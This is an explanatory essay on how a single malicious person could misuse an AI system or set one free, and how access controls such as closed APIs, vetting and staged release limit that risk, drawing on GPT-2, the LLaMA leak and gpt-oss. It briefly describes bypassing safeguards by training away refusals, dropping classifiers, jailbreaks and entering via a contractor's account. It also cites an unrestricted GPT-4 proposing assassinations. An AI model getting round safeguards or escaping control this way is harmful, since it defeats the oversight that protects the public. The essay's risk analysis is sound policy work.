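# How one malicious person could misuse or free an AI system, and how access controls limit that risk

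## Why one malicious person could be enough

AI misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose that its developer would forbid. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to build a bioweapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned for years that AI might help people develop biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026).

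Most harm on a very large scale has required many people. A government that wants to destroy a city needs scientists, soldiers and money, and its plan can fail if it loses any of them. The concern about AI is that a capable enough system could supply the skill and labour that a lone attacker lacks. If it did, one malicious person could be enough to cause such harm, even if nearly everyone else were decent. The risk depends on who can access such a system and in what form.

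### Weights, and which safeguards travel with them

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through its own service, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

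Developers have three main kinds of safeguard. Trained refusals come from extra training that teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Access controls are rules and mechanisms, such as accounts, identity checks and bans, that determine who may use a model, which functions they get and whether the developer can withdraw access.

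An AI system that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who worked with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, before the company had trained it to refuse. The model tried to fulfil any request, however vile, and in one role-play it proposed assassinating leading figures in AI. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but the company added the refusals to a model that already had these abilities.

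If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, access controls no longer work, because there is no account to close and no service to switch off. A licence may still forbid harmful use, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Classifiers are effectively lost too, because they run alongside the model and a person with a private copy can leave them out, even if the developer supplied them in the same package. Only the trained refusals remain, because they are part of the weights. A casual user who downloads the model will still encounter them, but a determined one can try to train them away. Guest and colleagues consider this risk serious enough to recommend limits on the open release of the most powerful models.

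Closed models are not safe either. Users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. But a developer who runs the service can notice such a bypass, fix it and ban the user, whereas nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied.

### Bengio's argument

The best-known argument for worrying about single individuals is in Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, sets out the argument in numbered steps.

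He begins with two hypotheses. Human brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence must be possible in a machine. And a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally overtake humans, because it can copy itself onto other computers, pool what all the copies have learned and read more or less the whole internet. From these he draws three claims:

- Claim 1: people could build a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans across the board, that pursues goals on its own.
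- Claim 2: such a system would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could behave in catastrophically harmful ways, unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
- Claim 3: people could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

Bengio concedes that these three claims show only what people could do, and leave open whether anyone would be foolish enough to do it. He responds that anger, hatred, cults and psychotic episodes already lead some people to violence. The damage stays limited because such people are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Their rarity would then be poor protection, because millions of people would have access to the recipe and one or a few who want mass harm would be enough.

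Bengio argues in a later set of questions and answers that this risk would remain even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Even if they knew how to build a superhuman AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own, someone could easily write software around it that turned its answers into actions. Programmers had already done this in a crude way with ChatGPT, in a project called Auto-GPT. Knowing how to build a safe AI is therefore not enough, because someone also has to make sure that everyone follows the safe method. Guest and colleagues also conclude that alignment is not enough, because of what they call the bad principal problem. If the principal, meaning whoever the AI is aligned with, wants to do harm, better alignment makes the harm easier.

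The argument depends on how accessible dangerous AI becomes. A recipe is of little use to a loner without the hardware, and Bengio's own worry depends on the code and hardware coming within reach of many people. He also said in 2023 that the AI of the day was not powerful enough for the purpose. If training a dangerous system continues to require enormous clusters of chips, a genocidal individual cannot train one, and governments can keep it that way by controlling who gets the chips, as Guest and colleagues recommend. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and somebody who gets hold of the weights can skip the training. The argument therefore seems more pressing for models that a company has already built than for models an attacker would have to build from nothing.

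The argument also does not require superintelligence. The same population step applies to smaller catastrophes if an AI system is capable enough to cause the particular harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an older and more general argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom thinks we were lucky in this, and asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. He considers responses such as secrecy, closing the physics departments and confiscating the glass, and finds that each would eventually fail or would wreck ordinary life.

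Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as either the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

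Bostrom's "Type-1" vulnerability, the one that concerns lone attackers, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. Most cities would probably survive if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years.

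That comparison suggests that one person is enough only where a single success does all the damage. If each weapon destroys one city, it takes hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom claims there would be hundreds if such bombs were easy to make. Most misuse of AI is far less destructive than either case. A fraud or a break-in at one company can do serious harm without threatening civilisation, so any claim that one person is enough needs to be tied to a particular level of harm.

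Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. His warning has some merit, because by Bostrom's reasoning a general defence would need real-time surveillance of everybody. Bengio also fears lone attackers but rejects a surveillance state, because he expects such a government to care mostly about keeping its own power. Bostrom also discusses more modest measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service so that people need not own the machines, much as a closed AI model is offered.

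### People who mean well and misjudge

People can cause harm without intending to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which every member wants the common good and any member can act alone. Each member estimates how good some action would be, and honest errors make some estimates too high and others too low. A harmful action will still happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

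If each of N members of a group has a chance p of wrongly judging an action to be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which the action's true value is −1 and the members' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the action, and with only four members the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent. The paper's historical examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

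They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation should share information, hold a vote or defer to existing institutions. They admit that history does not clearly support this principle, because much of what we now regard as progress came from people who ignored their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, builds on that admission.

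The dispute concerns people who can be persuaded, but a malicious person already knows that others disapprove, and no vote or shared analysis will change his mind. The only remedies left are to keep the means from him, catch him or limit the harm from his attack. Well-meaning people can also give him the means by mistake. Suppose ten developers each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is about 82 per cent, and anyone with bad intentions can then download the model.

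### Putting numbers on it

The same formula works for malicious actors with one more term. Let N be the number of people who have access to a capable model, p the chance that any one of them tries to cause a given catastrophe, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. One person brings the catastrophe about with probability ps and doesn't with probability 1 − ps. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

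P = 1 − (1 − ps)^N

We can set p to one in a million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, although this is his judgement and isn't based on a survey. We can set s to 0.1 as an illustration.

| People with access (N) | Chance of at least one success (P) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.01% |
| 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 million | about 9.5% |
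| 10 million | about 63% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% |

While the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access. Cutting access from a million people to a thousand cuts the risk by a factor of about 950. Bengio makes a similar point about his own estimate, which multiplies the chance that a midsize company can afford superhuman AI, the chance that somebody then misdirects it (on purpose or by mistake) and the chance that existing defences fail. He says that restricting access a thousandfold would reduce the result by almost as much. This holds only while the risk is small. Cutting access from a hundred million people to a hundred thousand lowers the risk from near-certainty to 1 per cent, a hundredfold improvement. A restriction that still leaves ten million people with access reduces the risk by much less than it reduces the number of people.

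The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built nearly the same model for biotechnology, with time added. He multiplies the number of people (or groups, or states) able to end civilisation by the yearly chance that any one of them does it. The median survival time in years is then about 0.7 divided by that product. If the 9.5 per cent in the table were a yearly risk, the median wait for a catastrophe would be about seven years. To estimate how many people might soon have the skill, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. This count measures general competence, and Sotos grants that far fewer people engineer organisms. If 10,000 people had the means and each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of using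 them, civilisation would reach a 1 per cent risk of ending in about ten years.

Real figures will not follow the formula closely, and the reasons bear directly on what access controls can do.

Because people differ, a more realistic version uses a separate p and s for each person and multiplies the separate chances of nothing happening. One person who is certain to try and has a one-in-ten chance of success then poses a 10 per cent risk alone, slightly more than a million average people combined. Sotos notes the extreme case of somebody who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation. His model assumes that the technology never fails, so expected survival then drops to zero.

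Attackers also seek access. The formula works if the thousand people with access are a random sample of humanity. If one of them joined to use the model for an attack, the risk is about 10 per cent, a thousand times the 0.01 per cent in the table.

Vetting does not remove people at random, so it can lower the risk by much more than the formula suggests if it keeps out the few who are dangerous. It can also do worse. A scheme that turns away a million hobbyists but admits one patient attacker with good credentials reduces N and barely lowers the risk. The people who pass also tend to be experts, whose s is higher. Bostrom sees real value in screening while a technology is still confined to a small group, such as the staff of a particular kind of laboratory. Once it has spread, he thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is consistent with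 the formula, in which halving p roughly halves the risk only when the risk is small. One person in a million worldwide is some 8,000 people, and if a handful of them would be enough, reducing their number to 4,000 makes little difference.

The value of p is also unknown. Sotos says that spreading the probability around its average makes survival less likely. This is true when the probability differs between people, but false when the uncertainty applies to everyone at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that ps is one in a million for everyone, and that otherwise it is zero. The average is the same as in the table, but with a million people the risk is about 6.3 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. Attempts are also not independent in practice. Bostrom expects a first successful attack to give other people the idea.

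All this makes the percentages close to worthless as forecasts. The formula is useful for seeing which quantities a given measure changes.

### The least protected copy

N is the number of people who can reach a capable model by any route, and there are usually several routes. The public may use the model through a website with every safeguard switched on, while a business partner has an early version with fewer safeguards, the developer's staff can access the weights, and a thief may have a file of them. Each of these counts as a separate copy, even when the weights are identical, because each requires a different amount of money, skill and time from an attacker and carries a different risk of arrest.

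For a given harm, the least protected copy is the one that is easiest for an attacker to use, among those capable enough to help cause that harm. Less capable copies have to be excluded. A model that can't help with a pathogen doesn't add to the danger from pathogens, even if it complies with every request. Small open-weight models without safeguards are also easy to find, so if they counted, one of them would always be the least protected copy, and no safeguard on a more capable model could matter.

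The least protected copy of an AI system that is capable enough to help an attacker depends on the harm. For writing a fraudulent email, it may be a free download. For a difficult cyberattack, it might be a single restricted system, and for some harms, no copy may be capable enough yet. It also depends on the attacker, since an employee with a valid login needs less effort than a stranger to use the same copy. It can change over time as weaker models improve and become capable enough.

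A developer can fail to stop an attacker even if it makes no mistakes in its own public service. Better safeguards there don't help if the attacker has an easier way to get an adequate copy of a model. Closing the easiest route helps only to the extent that the next easiest is harder, which is the reasoning behind judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. Treating a model as either adequate or not is a simplification, since capability comes in degrees and an attacker may prefer a better-guarded model that gives him better odds of success.

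### Defenders have AI too

Nearly everybody who uses a powerful AI will be harmless, and many of them will be doctors, security engineers and police. One attacker with a model may not be able to beat all of them with theirs. In the formula, good defence lowers s, and lowering s a hundredfold has the same effect as cutting N a hundredfold.

Bengio accepts much of this. He would like safe AI systems to be used for detecting pathogens and for computer security, and he wants to restrict access only for superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. But he doesn't trust defence alone, partly because defensive AI must itself be safe and aligned, which is still an open problem. His main worry is that someone could find an improvement that suddenly puts one system far ahead of all the others. For a while, whoever controlled that system would face no defenders of comparable strength.

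Sotos's more practical reply is that inventing a defence is not enough, and for biological attacks I find that hard to answer. Unless people are already vaccinated, somebody must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop, test and manufacture a remedy (perhaps in billions of doses), and get it to people, all before the disease has taken hold.

Software is different because a repair, once it exists, can reach millions of machines in days. The case for putting resilience ahead of restriction is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for epidemics.

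### Intent rarely comes with competence

People who want to kill at random are rarely able to engineer a virus. *Transformer*'s "How worried should we be about AI biorisk?" describes the average American mass shooter as a man without particular expertise or access to resources. The formula does not account for this, because it multiplies an average p by an average s, while the risk depends on whether both are high in the same person. Suppose that exactly one person in a million is sure to try, but his lack of skill gives him only a one in a thousand chance of success. The risk is then 0.1 per cent rather than 9.5 per cent.

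AI might, however, raise a lone attacker's chance of success. If a model raised it from one in a thousand to one in ten, the risk would increase a hundredfold without anyone becoming more malicious. Transformer points out that this depends on whom the tools help most, and how much they help novices has to be tested by experiment. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats the lone attacker who engineers a virus to start an epidemic as one narrow scenario among several. It recommends combining numerical estimates with expert judgement to show which premises experts disagree on.

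People willing to cause mass destruction are rare, but they exist. Bostrom gives the examples of Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Both were organisations with money and members, which is somewhat reassuring about people acting alone, but less so if AI can do the members' work.

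### Who the one person might be

Four kinds of actor can fill the role, and they differ in what they want and in which copy they can reach:

- An outside user has no special position and comes in through the public service or a download. There are more of these than of anyone else, and almost all are harmless.
- An extremist already has a violent aim and looks to AI for help with it. Here p is high and the doubt is about s.
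- An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that an employer legitimately gave. Insiders are few, but they often have the competence that outsiders lack, and the safeguards on the public service may not stand in their way.
- A person who wants to free an AI deliberately lets a system run with its own goals and resources outside anyone's control. Some may want destruction. Others may believe that they are doing right by the AI or by the world, which puts them closer to Thomas Austin and his rabbits than to Aum Shinrikyo.

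## Two early restricted releases: GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a much more capable language model, and offered its weights only to researchers it had approved. GPT-2 stayed restricted for about six months, until students published a model they had built to match it, while LLaMA stayed restricted for about a week.

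### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. A language model's size is its number of weights, also called parameters, and larger versions of the same model generally write more convincing text. OpenAI published the smallest version first and the others at roughly three-month intervals, and looked for signs of harm before each step. This is called a staged release.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
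|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how believable they found text from the three larger versions.

OpenAI also withheld the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such systems. It mostly feared that a good enough model would let someone flood the internet with fake news, spam or phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords) without human writers. These harms are real, but they are far smaller than the catastrophes that worry Bengio, so we can learn more from the episode about how a restriction works than about how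 much damage one person could do.

### What OpenAI learned between the releases

OpenAI let four research groups study the full model before its release, and drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models with such partners. A group at Cornell tested whether people believed the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon group studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin group studied whether software could recognise its output. In its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that taking on more partners would raise the risk of a leak.

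In August OpenAI published an early result from Cornell, in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a disinformation team would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

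The comparison between sizes, however, gave OpenAI a reason to publish the largest version. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19, and anyone could already download the model that was almost as convincing. Judging a release by its marginal risk in this way is sensible up to a point. But a developer that compares each release only with the previous one can gradually work up to releasing a model that it would have refused to release all at once.

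Reliable detection would have made GPT-2 less dangerous, because websites could have removed its text. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid 90s per cent. In November it published its own detector, which recognised about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version. OpenAI didn't consider this good enough to use alone, and had earlier said a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy.

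A detector has to be this accurate because people write most of what a website has to check. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag 990. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen texts, made the output harder to detect, and it conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

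To imitate what an extremist might do, the Middlebury group fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for these ideologies. Detection software was not very accurate on this text, although it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could have used GPT-2 in this way, but it did not show whether any of them would, or whether synthetic propaganda would persuade anyone.

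OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for this and no cases of misuse. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding also mostly covers the three smaller versions, since OpenAI had not yet published the largest.

### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI had withheld the larger models' weights and the training data, but its paper described how GPT-2 worked, and others had the computing power to train similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

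Many developers limited what they released. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model called Grover and initially withheld its large versions. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, about the size OpenAI had already released. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 and withheld his copy that summer. But later in August, two Brown University students published their replica of the largest version of GPT-2 for anyone to download.

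As in the unilateralist's curse, one decision to publish made a model of this size available even though everyone else had decided to wait, so an attacker who wanted one no longer needed OpenAI's copy.

OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway. Others had released larger language models by the time it published the last version in November. OpenAI said it had continued so that future developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

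Solaiman (2023) recalls in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that GPT-2's staged release set off a debate, and that some AI researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's stated aim was to study the risks and work out norms for responsible publication. It spent nine months gathering evidence and published results that weakened its case for caution, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted headlines. But the headlines came at the start, when OpenAI had little evidence of danger. OpenAI could have had both motives, and nothing it published can settle the question.

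It is also hard to know what the delay prevented, but judging by OpenAI's own findings, it probably prevented little. OpenAI found no cases of anyone misusing the 774-million-parameter version, which was almost as convincing as the largest one.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the GPT-2 release one of his case studies. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on his 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to describe how they had begun to restrict what they shared. His main proposal is in a separate chapter, *Structured Access* (2022). It argues that developers were wrong to treat release as a choice about which information to publish and which to withhold, because a trained model is also a tool that people can use without owning a copy.

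Shevlane classes the GPT-2 release as "selective disclosure" and thinks this approach has basic faults. Model size is a crude thing to restrict, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. The developer also loses control of every copy that users download. He also doubts that any level of disclosure allows only good uses. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the final code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could get no text from the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete system.

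Under structured access, the developer keeps the model closed and runs it as a service. OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It offered the model through a web page and an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model.

Every request then passes through the developer, which can monitor what people do. It can cap each user's requests, which also makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers. It can offer different functions to different users. OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it banned, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. A developer can revise such rules as it learns more, close the account of someone who breaks them, or withdraw a capability from everyone.

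A download allows almost none of this. Shevlane discusses licence keys that expire and technical methods that make weights harder to alter, but he considers them less secure than a service, and they don't let the developer see what users are doing.

The power to withdraw access matters most for a new technology. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* relates this power to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that misjudges a model's dangers can still correct the mistake if it runs the model as a service.

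Restricted access limits what outside researchers can study. Through a basic API they can put questions to a model and read its answers, but they can't inspect the weights or trace how the model arrives at an answer. Shevlane points out that people did useful work on GPT-3 within these limits, including studies of its truthfulness and biases, and that OpenAI later allowed some fine-tuning. He would like developers to go further. They could give approved researchers special logins with deeper access, let them study earlier stages of training, or run the researchers' own analysis programs on the model and send back the results. All of these need the cooperation of the developer, which may not welcome research that finds problems with its product.

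Critics object more broadly that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy doesn't spread power as evenly as people assume. If handcuffs became widely available, he says, the power to arrest people would not become more equal. This argument is fair for surveillance tools, which mostly help people who already have authority, but less convincing for a tool that writes text or code, which a small business can use as well as a large one. And until a government or independent body sets the rules, the companies set them.

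### LLaMA and its approved researchers

Meta let researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model so that they would not be limited to an API. *Introducing LLaMA*, which Meta published on 24 February 2023, said that restricted access to large models had kept researchers from understanding how these models work and had slowed progress on bias, toxicity and false information. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters.

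Meta restricted access to LLaMA. Researchers had to apply through a link in Meta's paper, and Meta decided case by case. It would consider academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Meta said it wanted "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". IEEE Spectrum reported that in 2022 Meta had also offered an earlier model, OPT-175B, only on request and for noncommercial use.

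LLaMA was a more attractive target for a leak than GPT-2 would have been. Willison's post *Introducing LLaMA* highlighted a claim in Meta's paper that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. Models are often too large for ordinary people to run even with the weights, which Solaiman counts as a separate barrier, but this barrier was low for the smaller versions of LLaMA.

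Solaiman's paper, published in the same month as LLaMA, calls restricted downloads unreliable as a technical control, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot check whether they are passing on passwords or weights. She still thinks such a restriction does some good, since it makes sharing harder. A similar leak had already happened in 2022 to the London company Stability AI. It first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

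### The leak

On Friday 3 March 2023, a week after Meta's announcement, somebody posted a link to the LLaMA weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread quickly through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another's computers. CyberScoop reported that someone submitted a request to add the link to Meta's research page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A researcher who compared the leaked files with the official ones told The Verge that they matched.

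Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It declined to discuss the source of the files, so it isn't publicly clear whether an approved researcher leaked them on purpose, was careless with them, or had applied under false pretences. Meta also sent takedown requests, and one user's copy on GitHub went offline after the company complained of copyright infringement.

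A takedown request works on a company that stores a file, because the company can delete it. On BitTorrent, users store the file and share it with each other, so it stays available to everyone as long as one person shares a complete copy. Deleting ninety-nine copies out of a hundred therefore changes very little. Even if Meta had found the leaker, sued and won, LLaMA would have remained just as available.

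A restriction on downloads works only if every recipient keeps the file private. If n people receive it and each has a chance q of letting it out, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for malicious attackers. If q is 1 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 4 per cent with four recipients (the number of OpenAI's partner organisations for GPT-2), 63 per cent with a hundred, and over 99.9 per cent with a thousand. The real value of q depends on how carefully the developer chooses recipients, and an organisation with many staff should count as more than one recipient. A company that wants a whole research community to examine its model needs a large n, and would have to vet people extraordinarily well to keep the chance of a leak low.

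### What people did with LLaMA

Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down, and they held back the weights while they discussed this with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. It concludes that openness does more good than harm. The observation about bad actors also supports the opposite conclusion, that Meta should not have shared the files at all.

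Some users used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. There was little evidence of anything worse. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge cited in its coverage of the leak, noted that people had long predicted malicious uses of language models, yet there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count the many students who cheat or websites full of AI-written spam, because the people responsible do not intend harm.

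On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said Meta had apparently made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the files from spreading, and whether it had considered an API or a closed test environment instead.

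They also complained that LLaMA had hardly any safeguards of its own. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. An attacker who wanted such a note did not have to remove any refusals from the leaked weights. For this kind of fraud, LLaMA may well have been the least protected capable model at the time.

The letter makes a stronger case that Meta was careless than that LLaMA had caused harm. Its examples of what people had done with LLaMA are the Tinder profiles and Alpaca's false or troubling answers. On crime, the senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model. They also acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed model, and that open models help researchers find weaknesses. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg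 declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and the company soon released a successor, Llama 2, under a much looser licence.

### Grading access by level and by user

Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system, ranging from closed to open. At several of these levels, a developer can also choose who gets access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
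|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple page for sending requests | Midjourney |
| API | Requests from other programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | GPT-J |

Risks become harder to control towards the bottom of the table, while outside research and audits become easier.

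*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who receives a model early, because an auditor chosen by the developer may fear losing access after publishing something unflattering. The survey also recommends independent audits during the staged release, before everyone has the model.

In a later, more detailed proposal, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) recommend that companies draw up a grid of kinds of access and groups of users. A government safety institute might receive the weights, trusted researchers might fine-tune the model through an API, and the public might get a chat page. For each combination, the company would test what the model can do with that kind of access, estimate the group's skill, time and resources, and commit in advance to conditions for granting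 or withdrawing access. Kembery and Reed found most existing company policies too vague for this. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one.

The grid is useful for services, where the company can move a group from one kind of access to another, but it can be misleading for weights. Such a grid would have listed LLaMA as "weights, for approved researchers", and a week later the public had the weights as well. Kembery and Reed do urge special caution about access that a company cannot take back. A company should assess a release of weights to any sizeable group as if the public might receive them.

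### Rebuilding a model and passing it on

Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2, while someone leaked LLaMA, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. If Meta had offered LLaMA only through an API, its approved researchers would have had no file to leak. But an API wouldn't have stopped the students who rebuilt GPT-2, because they didn't need OpenAI's weights, only the published method, suitable training text and enough computing power. A developer can make rebuilding harder by keeping its methods secret, and the cost of training keeps most people from copying the largest models. Neither obstacle is permanent, and neither helps once a rival publishes its own weights, as OpenAI did again years later with gpt-oss.

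Because rebuilding a model takes time, OpenAI had six months to measure how credible GPT-2's text was, test detectors and consult other developers before a replica appeared. The replica was also a separate model, which might have turned out worse than the original. By contrast, the people who downloaded LLaMA from BitTorrent got the exact model Meta had trained and paid only for the hardware to run it. Outside researchers had by then had at most a few days to study its risks.

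Outsiders can also get into a hosted model through someone else's access, as they did in 2026 when they reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. The company can still cut off that account, but Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA once people had their own copies of the weights.

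## gpt-oss: safeguards on a model that anyone can download

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and this time OpenAI did not stage the release or limit early access to approved researchers. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, nearly eighty times as many as the largest GPT-2, but it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer has. The licence lets anyone alter the models and sell the result.

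Anyone can download gpt-oss, so no access control limits how an attacker uses it. The only protection is whatever safeguards OpenAI built into the weights. OpenAI assumed these would fail, and before release it tried to measure how much harm the model could then help with.

### Reasons to publish weights

Published weights let outside researchers look inside a model, which a basic API does not. Researchers often need this access to study how a model arrives at its answers, known as interpretability research, and to check a company's claims about its own product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model close to the best of its day, independent researchers could do safety work on it without asking permission.

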